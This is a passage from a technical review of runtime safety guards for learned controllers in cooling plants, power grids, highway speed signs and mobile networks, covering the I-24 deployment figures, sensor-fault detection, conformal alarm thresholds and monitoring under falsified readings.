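When there are several commands, the layer divides the correction among them in proportion to their effect on the temperature. Suppose the policy also outputs a command to close a water valve by 10 points, and each point adds 0.1 °C. The prediction is now 29 °C, $g\cdot g$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 40. The layer cuts the fan reduction from 15 points to 7 and the valve closure from 10 to 6. The fan command changes more because each point of it has a larger effect on the temperature.

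Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They estimated $g$ from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Over ten training runs of each task, there were no violations with the layer, but many when penalties in the reward were used instead. The layer started correcting before the object reached the wall, because a moving spaceship can't stop within one step. For a data centre, they suggest a similar margin, with the layer's temperature limit set below the operator's real one.

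Their formula works only if a safe command exists and at most one limit affects the correction at a time. The second condition often fails on a power grid. *SAVER* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to reactive power on a simulated local grid with 13 connection points, where several voltages can be at their limits together. Its safety layer therefore uses a standard optimisation program instead of the formula. Over 14,420 test cases, the share with voltages more than 5 percent from normal fell from 10.82 to 0.01 percent. The guard used about 19 percent more reactive power than the unguarded policy and raised computing time from 9 to 19 milliseconds, for a controller that acts every six seconds.

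### The speed signs on Interstate 24

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, report how a mask and three corrections worked on a public road. On 8 March 2024, their policy took control of 67 signs (34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound) along 17 miles of Interstate 24. It made 34,032,683 decisions in six months.

Every sign uses the same network. Its inputs are two nearby sensors' readings of traffic speed and occupancy (how densely vehicles fill the road), plus the limit chosen for the next sign drivers will reach. The software therefore starts with the last sign on the route and works backwards, choosing a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each. Four rules then apply to the chosen limits.

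| Rule | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step-down mask | Removes any limit more than 10 mph above the next sign's | The next sign is at 40, so the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 |
| Speed matching | When the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, replaces it with the measured speed rounded up to a multiple of ten | The policy picks 30, but traffic is moving at 44 mph and the next sign is at 50, so the sign shows 50 |
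| Legal maximum | Lowers the limit to the highest one allowed on that stretch | 70 becomes 55 |
| Debounce | Lowers a sign that is higher than both its neighbours | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

When speed matching replaces a 30, the new limit is also at most 10 mph above the next sign's. The traffic management centre's software checks the limits again before posting them. In the debounce rule, the sign takes the higher of its neighbours' values, but Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper gave the lower value, which would turn the example into 30, 30, 50. Either the rule changed or one of the formulas contains a misprint. The difference matters to drivers, and an auditor could settle the question by checking the deployed code, which the team has published.

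### What counts as an override

According to the project's headline figure, the learned policy ran the signs up to 98 percent of the time without the guards intervening. That figure is accurate for the decisions it covers but excludes the 12 signs, six in each direction, where the legal maximum is below 70 mph.

| Share of decisions posted unchanged | All signs | Signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
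| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

With every sign included, the guards changed roughly five million of the 34 million decisions. Most of these changes were harmless. The network never learned that some stretches have lower speed limits, so on an empty road it outputs 70 and the software lowers it. Leaving these signs out is reasonable when judging how well the policy responds to traffic.

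The peak-hour figures are harder to dismiss. Nearly any sensible policy would choose 70 at night, and those easy decisions raise the daily average. The guards changed 13.5 percent of eastbound decisions at peak times, even at signs with the ordinary maximum. Speed matching accounted for 11.7 of those percentage points, so the policy fairly often chose 30 or 70 when the measured speed required a different limit.

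These figures exclude interventions by the step-down mask. If the next sign is at 40 and the network favours 70, the mask limits it to 30, 40 or 50, and the table counts the result as the policy's own decision. The true intervention rate must be at least as high as the published one, and could be much higher in heavy traffic, when the mask removes the most options. The team also released recorded inputs and outputs for a typical morning peak, so anyone could run the network with and without the mask and count the differences for that morning.

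*AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, published by CPS-VO, a website for researchers in computer-controlled physical systems, listed 70 million decisions, 55 million trips and "98% effectiveness". But an intervention rate does not measure effectiveness, because a policy that always posted a 60 mph limit might rarely trigger a guard and still be useless to drivers approaching a queue.

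### Warnings and crashes

Zhang and colleagues measured effectiveness separately, on a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They counted a warning as successful if a driver who was about to slow below 30 mph had passed a sign showing 30. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned system gave that warning 88.6 percent of the time. The older rule-based algorithm, running on the same data without controlling the signs, would have done so 74.4 percent of the time. The false warning rates were about equal, at 1.6 and 1.7 percent. When the team scored the learned system with the roadside radar data it used for its decisions, its success rate appeared to be 98 percent, which is a good reason to evaluate a controller with independent sensors.

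The learned system also reacted to unexpected congestion faster, in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the older algorithm and more than nine for the traffic centre's incident records. Some staff at the centre began to treat unusual sign activity as an incident alarm and used cameras to see what had happened.

The crash results are weaker evidence. The team compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. Crashes at times and places where the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one in the earlier year, fell 14 percent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Other crashes rose 12 percent, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The paper's headline reduction of 26 percent appears to come from adding those two percentages. Measured relative to the trend in other crashes, the reduction is about 24 percent. Total crashes barely changed, from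 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6 percent.

More importantly, the older algorithm controlled the signs for more than eight months of that second year, so the comparison may show that variable speed limits help, but not that the learned policy prevented crashes. Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, but the same caution applies.

In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* reported a 14 percent reduction in crashes on the corridor, based on a year and a half of deployment data. The department's companion summary, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2026), lists other improvements from the same project, including longer ramps, emergency pull-offs and upgraded traffic signals, so the speed limits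 may not account for the whole reduction. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page describes the project as in its second phase, with a team managing the corridor. This is consistent with the signs still being in service but doesn't establish which version of the policy controls them.

### Two guards on simulated grids

Two studies from 2026 tested guards on simulated power grids, where researchers can cause failures that no operator would permit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained policies to keep power lines within their thermal limits. In the main design, which is hierarchical, a policy chooses from a short list of actions that includes disconnecting one line and doing nothing. A shield then simulates one step ahead and vetoes any choice that would overload a line.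 Malik compares this design with a "flat" policy that controls the grid directly. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, and the small-grid runs began with the loss of a line. In the table, a loading of 1 means a line is at its thermal limit.

| Grid and controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | None (no shield) |
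| Small grid, flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | None (no shield) |
| Large grid, shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid, hierarchical policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | None (no shield) |
| Large grid, hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but lines still reached 114 percent of their limit on average, even though the shield rejects every action predicted to cause an overload. This is probably because it replaced vetoed actions with doing nothing, which can itself cause an overload after a line has failed. The shield also checked only one step ahead, and Malik acknowledges that overloads can develop later.

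Malik concludes that a hierarchy and a shield work best together. The small-grid results support this, but on the large grid the flat policy with no shield did almost exactly as well as the full design. The paper also describes the shield inconsistently, as searching for the nearest safe action in one place and as doing nothing in another, and it still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. Its numbers are therefore best treated as an illustration.

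In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) studied secondary frequency control, the slower regulation that adjusts power stations after the automatic first response. Shamseldein simulated a grid with 140 connection points and 48 generators, and reduced its inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide. The learned controller was a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It predicted the next adjustment from the last 3.2 seconds of readings and actions.

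The guard had two stages. One used a linear formula to estimate whether the new settings would overload any line. The other simulated one second of the grid's frequency and rejected the command if the frequency would change too quickly or fall to 59.4 hertz, the level at which utilities start disconnecting customers. After a rejection, conventional control set the generators for that step. The whole cycle took about 10 milliseconds.

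| Condition | Share of decisions replaced by conventional control |
|---|---|
| Early version, which chose generator settings outright | 100% |
| Final version, which chose changes to the settings | 0.78% |
| Final version, grid inertia reduced by half | 11.5% |
| Final version, grid inertia reduced by 15% or not at all | 99.9% |
| Separately retrained copy, decisions every 0.05 to 1 second | 95–100% |

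The low rate came from one trained network on a grid with 30 percent less inertia than the original. On the original grid, which should be easier to control, the guard rejected nearly every action the same network proposed. Shamseldein attributes this to training on the modified grid, but inertia in the training data ranged from 3 to 8 seconds, which includes the original grid's 5.2 seconds. Varying the conditions in training evidently did not produce a policy that worked across them.

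The simulated grid stayed within the guard's limits in all these cases, so the guard worked. But a system that rejects 99.9 percent of the learned controller's proposals is essentially a conventional controller, and the learned part adds little. The test was also lenient, because the simulation balanced supply and demand at each step, which held frequency near 60 hertz under any controller. The paper's headline result is a reduction of more than 99 percent in regulation error, but that error was already close to zero.

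### Whether the policy still matters

With Simplex, if the guard's argument holds for every possible policy, nobody needs to know how a particular policy works. This is correct for the limits that the guard enforces, as long as the recoverable set, the plant model, the readings and the fallback are sound. It also lets a supplier replace or retrain the network without anyone repeating a proof.

The grid studies show how much a shield depends on those conditions. Malik's shield used only a one-step prediction and had no recoverable set. When it was paired with a better policy, peak loading on the small grid fell from 1.14 to 0.85, so the policy was providing safety that the shield could not.

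A guard also covers only what its model includes. Shamseldein's frequency simulation treats all 48 generators as one machine, so it cannot detect regions of the grid swinging against one another. Conventional control raised the damping ratio of the main oscillation of this kind from 0.0098 to 0.0222, while the learned controller added no damping in the same analysis. Shamseldein cautions that the analysis relies on a linear approximation, which may not represent the transformer-based controller properly. The guard would accept the controller's commands either way, so somebody has to examine the policy to find out whether they make such oscillations worse.

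Many harmful actions are permitted. A cooling policy, for example, could be wasteful while staying within every temperature limit. Two controllers can also cause trouble together even when each behaves acceptably on its own. If a building's supply cable has 100 kilowatts to spare, a guard on the chillers and a guard on the car chargers might each approve an extra 60 kilowatts at the same moment. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe this problem in telecommunications networks, where separate controllers share the same resources. They propose recording the assumptions behind each approved decision and rechecking the decision when those assumptions change. This is still a research proposal, and they list conflict resolution and testing among the open problems.

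The claim therefore holds only for a narrow set of listed limits, not for the plant's overall behaviour. An operator with a sound guard can spend less effort proving that the network never lets the temperature exceed 32 °C, but still has to find out how the network behaves below that limit.

### Guards that are too cautious or switch too often

A safe guard can still make the learned controller pointless if its designer counts far fewer states as recoverable than really are. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the original Simplex designs described the recoverable set as an ellipse, which is mathematically convenient but leaves out many states that the baseline could handle. Later designs work backwards from the unsafe states to find which states really lead to them, so the main controller can operate in many more states.

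Another remedy is to have several fallbacks, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* describes. In the server hall, the guard might first raise the fan speed slightly, then hand over to the baseline if that is not enough, and shut down some servers as a last resort. The stronger measures make more states recoverable, so the guard can leave the learned controller in charge for longer.

A guard can also switch between controllers too often. Near the edge of the recoverable set, the learned controller may slow the fans and warm the hall, the baseline may then cool it, and the guard may hand control back a minute later, restarting the cycle. The temperature stays within its limit, but the fans wear out. The usual fix is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. For example, the baseline might take over as soon as the test fails, because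 delaying that switch would be unsafe, but keep control until the hall has been below 28.5 °C for ten minutes.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead proposes shifting control gradually, by sending the equipment a weighted average of the baseline controller's and the learned policy's commands. This avoids sudden jumps, but an average of a safe command and an unsafe one may still be unsafe. If the baseline command is 100 percent fan speed and the policy's is 20, equal weights give 60, which may be too slow to stop the hall overheating. The guard therefore has to test the blended command as well.

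### When no action is safe

Sometimes a guard cannot find a safe action. In the cooling trials, contradictory limits occasionally ruled out every candidate. In Chen and colleagues' voltage tests, the safety layer failed to find a safe command in 0.01 percent of cases (one or two out of 14,420). They suggest that the linear model was too crude, or that reactive power alone could not bring the voltages back within limits.

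The formula from Dalal and colleagues can hide this situation because it produces a number regardless. If the room in the earlier example is already at 28 °C, the formula turns the proposed reduction into an increase of 5 points. But if the fans are already running at 97 percent, only 3 points are available, and the room will stay above its limit. Software that only caps the command at 100 percent would not report that the guard had failed.

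Testing for recoverable states prevents most of these dead ends, because it rejects the earlier commands that lead to them. It can't help after a disturbance larger than the designer assumed, such as the loss of two power lines at once. In those cases, the guard can choose the command with the smallest predicted violation and raise an alarm. Physical protection, such as the relays that disconnect an overloaded line, should work independently of both the controller and its guard.

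### Policies that come to rely on the guard

A policy trained with a guard in place may never encounter the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose the fan controller is rewarded only for saving energy, and a safety layer corrects every command. The controller could then do well by always proposing the largest fan reduction, because the layer would trim it to keep the room at its 27 °C limit. The policy would learn nothing about temperature, and the layer would in effect be running the plant. Because the room would always be at its limit, a half-degree error in the layer's model would overheat it by half a degree.

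This does not always happen. In the spaceship task, Dalal and colleagues found that corrections became less frequent during training because the policy gradually learned to avoid the walls. Shamseldein reduced the share of proposals the guard rejected from 100 percent to about 1 percent by having the network predict changes to generator settings and penalising large changes during training.

A more direct remedy is to charge the policy for being corrected:

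$$r'_t=r_t-\kappa\,\lVert a^*_t-\mu_t\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the proposed command, $a^*_t$ is the one the guard sent, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily the difference is penalized. In the fan example, correcting a reduction from 15 points to 10 adds a penalty of $25\kappa$, and correcting it from 100 to 10 adds $8{,}100\kappa$, so training pushes the policy to learn where the limit is. If $\kappa$ is too large, the policy will stay so far from the limit that it saves little energy. After training, engineers can switch the guard off in simulation and count how often the policy breaks the limit without it.

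## Faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions

A runtime guard checks each command against the plant's current state, which it gets from sensors. The learned controller often uses the same sensors. If a thermometer reads 2 °C low, the controller outputs a command that suits a cooler hall, the guard approves it based on the same reading, and the hall overheats while every recorded temperature stays within its limit.

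A controller can also run into trouble with correct readings if the plant or the weather has moved outside the range it learned from, a problem called distribution shift. Luo and colleagues saw several kinds in their cooling plants. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them, and thermometers gradually drift out of calibration.

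### Two thermometers that disagreed

Each chiller had a thermometer for the water leaving it, and the shared supply pipe had another. The chiller used its own thermometer to reach its setpoint, but the 45 °F limit applied to the pipe. In the case Luo and colleagues describe, the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, so a setpoint of 45 °F gave a pipe reading of 43 °F. To keep the supply water as warm as the limit allowed, the learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a pipe reading of 45 °F.

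They present this as an improvement the controller found, and it was an improvement if the pipe sensor was accurate. But a difference between two sensors' readings doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

| Correct sensor | True water temperature with the chiller set to 45 °F | True water temperature with the chiller set to 47 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 43 °F | 45 °F, at the limit |
| Chiller | 45 °F, at the limit | 47 °F, over the limit |

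The pipe sensor reads 45 °F in both cases in the last column, so a guard that relies on it would approve the higher setpoint. A fixed rule of 45 °F would have stayed within the limit whichever sensor was wrong. The learned controller saved energy by using up an undocumented margin.

A third, freshly calibrated thermometer in the pipe would settle the question. So would a heat balance, because the condenser water has to carry away both the heat that the chiller takes from the building's water and the energy that its compressor uses. American engineers measure this heat in tons, which equal the flow in gallons per minute times the temperature change in °F, divided by 24.

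Suppose 1,200 gallons a minute return from the building at 55 °F, and the compressor's power is equivalent to 75 tons. If the chiller cools the water to 45 °F, it removes 500 tons, and the condenser water carries away 575. If it cools the water only to 47 °F, it removes 400 tons, and the condenser water carries away 475. At a condenser flow of 1,500 gallons a minute, the condenser water warms by 9.2 °F in the first case and 7.6 °F in the second. Engineers can measure that difference if the flow meters and the other thermometers are reasonably accurate.

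The team also had a simple check for such disagreements. When only one chiller runs, its outlet and the shared pipe carry the same water, so their readings should nearly match. Plots of these periods showed that the readings sometimes didn't match, and that the relationship between them changed abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors.

Recalibrating a sensor can itself cause a violation. Once a technician corrects a chiller sensor that was reading 2 °F high, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F instead of 45 °F. The networks retrained daily on both old and new data, so they might have taken some time to adjust. As a safeguard, control returned automatically to the baseline if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerable amount, and someone at Trane then had to switch the learned controller back on. This safeguard would not have worked if the pipe sensor was the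 faulty one.

### Checking one sensor at a time

The simplest detectors are range checks, which reject impossible values, and rate checks, which reject impossible jumps, and they catch many faults. Luo and colleagues found missing data, implausible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors, and sensors whose units differed from those in the written limits. Their software caught many of these problems automatically, but engineers found others only by studying the controller's performance or noticing that the plant had gone back to the baseline.

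*Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) compares a meter's readings with a forecast and tracks the average and spread of the error. A dead sensor changes both, a loss of precision changes the spread, and a sudden bias changes the average. Slow drift passes both checks because it moves the average so gradually that it can look like an ordinary change in operating conditions.

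The effect of sensor error depends on the controller. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated a building whose ventilation speeds up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. With normal sensor drift, the controller's decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect readings 2.59 percent of the time. Eight times as much drift raised this to 7 percent, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Checking for out-of-range readings and sudden jumps, combined with smoothing, did not help, and smoothing alone raised the disagreement under normal drift to 6.31 percent.

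Errors were less likely to matter in this test because the ventilation has only two settings, so a small error changes the setting only near the threshold. The errors also led to unnecessary and missed boosts about equally often. If a controller deliberately holds water at its limit, even a small error can push the water past it.

Tighter checks would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms. A common rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the sensor's average. If readings follow a bell curve, the rule flags 0.27 percent of normal ones. With 50 sensors read every five minutes, that is about 39 false alarms a day.

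*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through an extreme case in which 100,000 sensor channels are tested every second. Limiting alarms caused by chance to one every ten days would require a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations, which could hide a slowly developing fault. The paper recommends keeping hard limits for immediate danger and checking for slower faults using persistence, rates of change and combinations of sensors.

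### Checking sensors against one another

A set of readings can be abnormal even if each one is ordinary. High cooling load and low water flow are each normal, but together they may mean that a sensor has failed.

An autoencoder is a neural network that can detect such combinations. It compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Engineers train it on normal operation and use its reconstruction error as the score:

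$$z=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the list of readings and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version. If load and flow have always risen together, the network can store them as one number, and it will then do a poor job of rebuilding a high load paired with a low flow. A very flexible autoencoder may also rebuild abnormal readings well, so the score stays low.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older method that does much the same with linear formulas. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) tested it on a cooling-system sensor with a simulated drift of 2.5 °C over two days. Ordinary PCA flagged 111 of 1,032 faulty samples, all near the end. A version that used knowledge of the system's layout detected the drift on the first day.

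Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also serve as a score for how unfamiliar conditions are. The cooling controller already used the spread of its ten networks' predictions to reject uncertain actions, and the same spread could signal unfamiliar weather. But it would not reveal a pipe sensor that had read 2 °F low throughout training, because all ten networks would have learned from the same false readings.

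Feedback makes faults harder to see because a control loop works to cancel the effects of a disturbance. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. All five were more than 85 percent accurate on one fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. On a similar fault in the condenser's cooling water, accuracy ranged from 16 percent for principal component analysis to 99.7 percent for a set of models that each predicted one sensor from all the others. An autoencoder reached 66 percent. Feedback may explain the low scores, though the study didn't test this.

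In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), principal component analysis (PCA) missed every simulated fault in a set of ten copies of the same process. The paper attributes this to the curved relationships that feedback loops create between readings.

Published averages on this benchmark also overstate performance. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports that most studies leave out three of the 20 faults because researchers consider them undetectable. Ammar Khodja and colleagues omit the same three.

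### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold from past scores without assuming that they follow a bell curve. Engineers collect $n$ scores from normal operation, using data that played no part in training the detector. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

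$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 scores and a 5 percent target, $k$ is $200\times0.95=190$. The threshold is the 190th smallest score, and any higher score raises an alarm.

This works because, if a new score from normal operation and the 199 old ones all come from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10 in 200, or 5 percent. The method limits false alarms but not missed faults, so even a detector that produced random scores would meet the same false-alarm target.

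A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per decision still means about 14 false alarms a day at a plant that decides every five minutes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots, calibrates on complete successful runs, so its target false-alarm rate applies to a whole run rather than to each decision. A plant could similarly calibrate on the highest score from each normal day. With 199 such days, setting the alarm threshold at the 190th smallest of these scores would give one false alarm about every 20 days. A target of one false alarm a year would require at least 364 normal days of data.

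The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 200 scores is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. As a heat exchanger gets dirtier, later scores tend to be higher than earlier ones, so a new score has more than a 5 percent chance of being in the top ten.

Feedback also breaks it, because each command affects the readings that follow, and high scores tend to come in runs. Overlapping forecasts make this worse. The cooling networks predicted 15 minutes ahead every five minutes, so one surge in load could affect three successive errors. At that rate, 199 scores cover less than 17 hours and may reflect little more than one day's weather. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds that the problem can grow when a monitor shares its scores with a model that keeps adapting.

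One of the two main remedies is robust conformal prediction, which assumes that conditions have changed by no more than a stated amount. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies it to runtime monitoring. If the change can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, engineers calibrate for 2 percent false alarms instead of 5, which means using the 196th smallest of the 199 scores. If the change could be 5 points or more, no threshold would guarantee the 5 percent target. It is difficult to know before a heatwave how large the change could be.

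Adaptive conformal prediction continually adjusts the threshold based on recent errors. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) explains that this can handle any shift, though with a slightly weaker guarantee. But if the errors come from comparing forecasts with a drifting sensor, the threshold may adapt to the drift and hide it.

A guard can use the same idea to put an error band around its forecasts. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes an override that acts when the worst outcome within the band would break a rule. The override resembles the cooling controller's pessimistic test on each action, but its margin comes from past forecast errors rather than from disagreement between networks. The band covers errors in predicting the sensor's reading, but that reading may still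 differ from the true temperature.

### How often detectors miss

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. It introduced nine kinds of fault, set each detector's threshold to catch 95 percent of the faulty time steps, and measured how many normal steps the detector also flagged. A detector no better than chance would flag about 95 percent of the normal steps.

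| Fault | Lowest false-alarm rate of any detector |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | 0% |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | 0% |
| Sudden change in how the craft moves | 17% |
| The same change, building up gradually | 49% |
| Engine control sticking on one command | 51% |
| Sensor readings arriving late | 85% |

The best detector overall predicted the craft's next state from its present state and the command, and flagged large prediction errors. It averaged 38 percent false alarms over the nine faults, compared with 64 percent for ensemble disagreement and 67 percent for reconstruction error. Its standard threshold was the highest score it had produced on normal test data. With that threshold, it took an average of 326 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm after a gradual change began, so it often raised none.

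A follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), covered 15 detectors and six simulated tasks. The best false-alarm rate was 12.8 percent, again with 95 percent of faulty steps caught. The follow-up used only four kinds of fault, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. At a cooling plant with 288 decisions a day, a 12.8 percent rate would mean about 37 false alarms daily.

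Eight of the 15 detectors also appeared to find faults in runs that had none, because their scores changed between the start and end of a run. The researchers avoided this by comparing each faulty run with a normal one at the same time step. A plant operator has a similar reason to compare a hot July afternoon with other hot July afternoons rather than with spring days.

Detectors that perform well in simulation may do worse on real equipment. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, allowing false alarms on only 0.1 percent of normal data. With moderate simulated disturbances, older statistical methods caught everything in six of seven cases on the simulator. Their detection rates fell on the real plant's data, where neural networks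 did worst. The detectors ranked in broadly the same order on both, so a simulator may help engineers choose a detector, but they need data from their own plant to estimate how much it will miss.

Detection is easier when engineers know which fault they are looking for. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) added simulated overheating to temperature records from ships' motors. While normal temperatures were drifting upwards, a detector that adjusted for the drift caught 89.5 percent of the overheating events, missed the other 95, and raised ten false alarms.

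### When someone falsifies the readings

A detector that catches accidental faults may miss falsified readings, because the person falsifying them can try to make them look normal. CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, from a US transport research centre, describes a simulation of four intersections in Minnesota. The learned signal controller normally did better than a fixed timetable, but false vehicle counts quickly made it worse. They had no effect on the timetable, which uses no live data. Raphael Stern, who led the research, suggests comparing counts between intersections to find inconsistencies. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports studies by Saman Zonouz's laboratory showing that false data can mislead AI systems. Zonouz argues that the grid should be able to keep running safely when such a system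 fails.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (October 2026) works out when a monitor can still protect a mobile network despite false readings. A learned controller balances load between neighbouring cells, and the monitor hands over to a trusted fallback if a cell is heading for overload. Some of the monitor's data comes from customers' phones, which the operator doesn't control, and the rest comes from counters inside the base stations.

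A system is observable if its readings over a period, together with a model of its behavior, are enough to work out its state. It is *k-sparse observable* if it remains observable after losing any $k$ of its measurement channels. Suppose that up to $q$ channels may carry false values of any size. Al-Eryani proves that, with no measurement noise, a monitor can both guarantee safety and avoid interrupting a system that is still well within its limits if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. The "only if" part also assumes that the learned controller can push the system in the direction that the false readings hide.

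The two thermometers in the cooling plant show why the number is $2q$. If one of them may be wrong, $q$ is 1, and the plant must remain observable after losing any two channels. With only two thermometers, that would leave no readings at all. If they read 45 and 47 °F, either could be the faulty one, and no computation can determine which. With a third thermometer, two will agree, and the monitor can discard the reading that differs.

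The same arithmetic applies to guards in other infrastructure, and a channel counts as false whether its fault is accidental or deliberate. Identical sensors protect against $q$ wrong readings only if there are at least $2q+1$ of them. They also need to fail independently, so three thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference are no better than one. Another kind of measurement, such as the heat balance, can provide the extra evidence if the model linking it to the temperature is good enough.

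An operator can also reduce the number of sensors needed by estimating only the quantity that matters to safety. In Al-Eryani's six-cell example, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to estimate the load in every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load. Another way is to add measurements that an attacker can't reach. With two trusted base-station counters, the monitor could tolerate one false phone-based channel. With three, it could work out the network's state from the counters alone, even if all six phone-based channels were false.

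If there aren't enough independent measurements, the monitor can assume the worst state that fits the evidence. In the cooling plant, it would act as if the water were at 47 °F until someone found out which thermometer was right. This keeps the plant safe as long as the true state is among those considered. However, it wastes energy, and someone who can falsify readings can force the plant onto its fallback.

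The exact numbers apply to a small, simplified network and depend on an accurate model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, an error of about 0.14 percent made the system appear to tolerate three false channels instead of one. The extra channels provided information so faint that any real measurement noise would hide it. Engineers therefore need to check both whether the remaining sensors reveal the state in theory and how strongly they reveal it.

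### What an alarm should set off

Alerting staff with an alarm costs little and suits a plant that changes slowly, but staff would soon learn to ignore it if there were 37 false alarms a day. Automatic responses need a more reliable trigger, such as a high score that lasts for several readings.

Narrower limits are a good first response when the size of the possible error is known. In the cooling plant, lowering the limit on the pipe reading from 45 to 43 °F would keep the true temperature at or below 45 °F whichever thermometer was wrong. The learned controller could keep running the plant, which would use some extra energy. Narrower limits don't work for a dead sensor, whose error has no known bound, or for weather so unusual that the controller's predictions are unreliable.

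In those cases the usual response is to hand control to the baseline controller, as in the Simplex design. Whether this helps depends on what caused the alarm. A fixed signal timetable is a good fallback when vehicle counts are wrong, because it doesn't use them, but a baseline that uses the faulty pipe sensor to adjust the chillers would repeat the learned controller's mistake.

Knowing which reading caused an alarm is helpful but can mislead. Ammar Khodja and colleagues rank sensors by their contribution to the reconstruction error. When the reactor's cooling water arrived at the wrong temperature, the cooling-water flow contributed most, so a technician following the ranking would check the flow meter first.

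Unfamiliar conditions are harder, because the baseline may be outside its normal range as well. Suppose a cooling plant has never run at outdoor temperatures above 38 °C, and the detector raises an alarm at 41 °C. Nobody has tested the hand-written rules at that temperature either, and every chiller may already be running at full power, in which case switching to those rules adds no cooling. Al-Eryani found a similar limit in a simulated surge in demand with no false readings. The fallback kept the network safe with up to two extra connections per time step in one cell, but failed with five. The monitor had detected the surge correctly and switched when it should have, but the fallback didn't have enough capacity to handle it.

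The baseline therefore has to take over while the plant is still recoverable, with a margin for the detector's delay. If a hall is warming by 0.2 °C a minute and the detector needs ten minutes to raise an alarm, the hall will be 2 °C warmer by the time the baseline takes over. Once the plant is outside the range the baseline can handle, the demand on it has to be reduced, for example by shutting down some servers.

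## Inspecting a controller's decisions without verbal explanations

In a sensitivity test, engineers change one input to a copy of a learned controller and compare the response with the one expected from physics. If the chilled-water setpoint rises by half a degree and everything else stays the same, the chillers do less work, so a network that predicts the plant's power use should predict a small drop. If it predicts no change, it has not learned what the setpoint does.

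### The network that ignored its own commands

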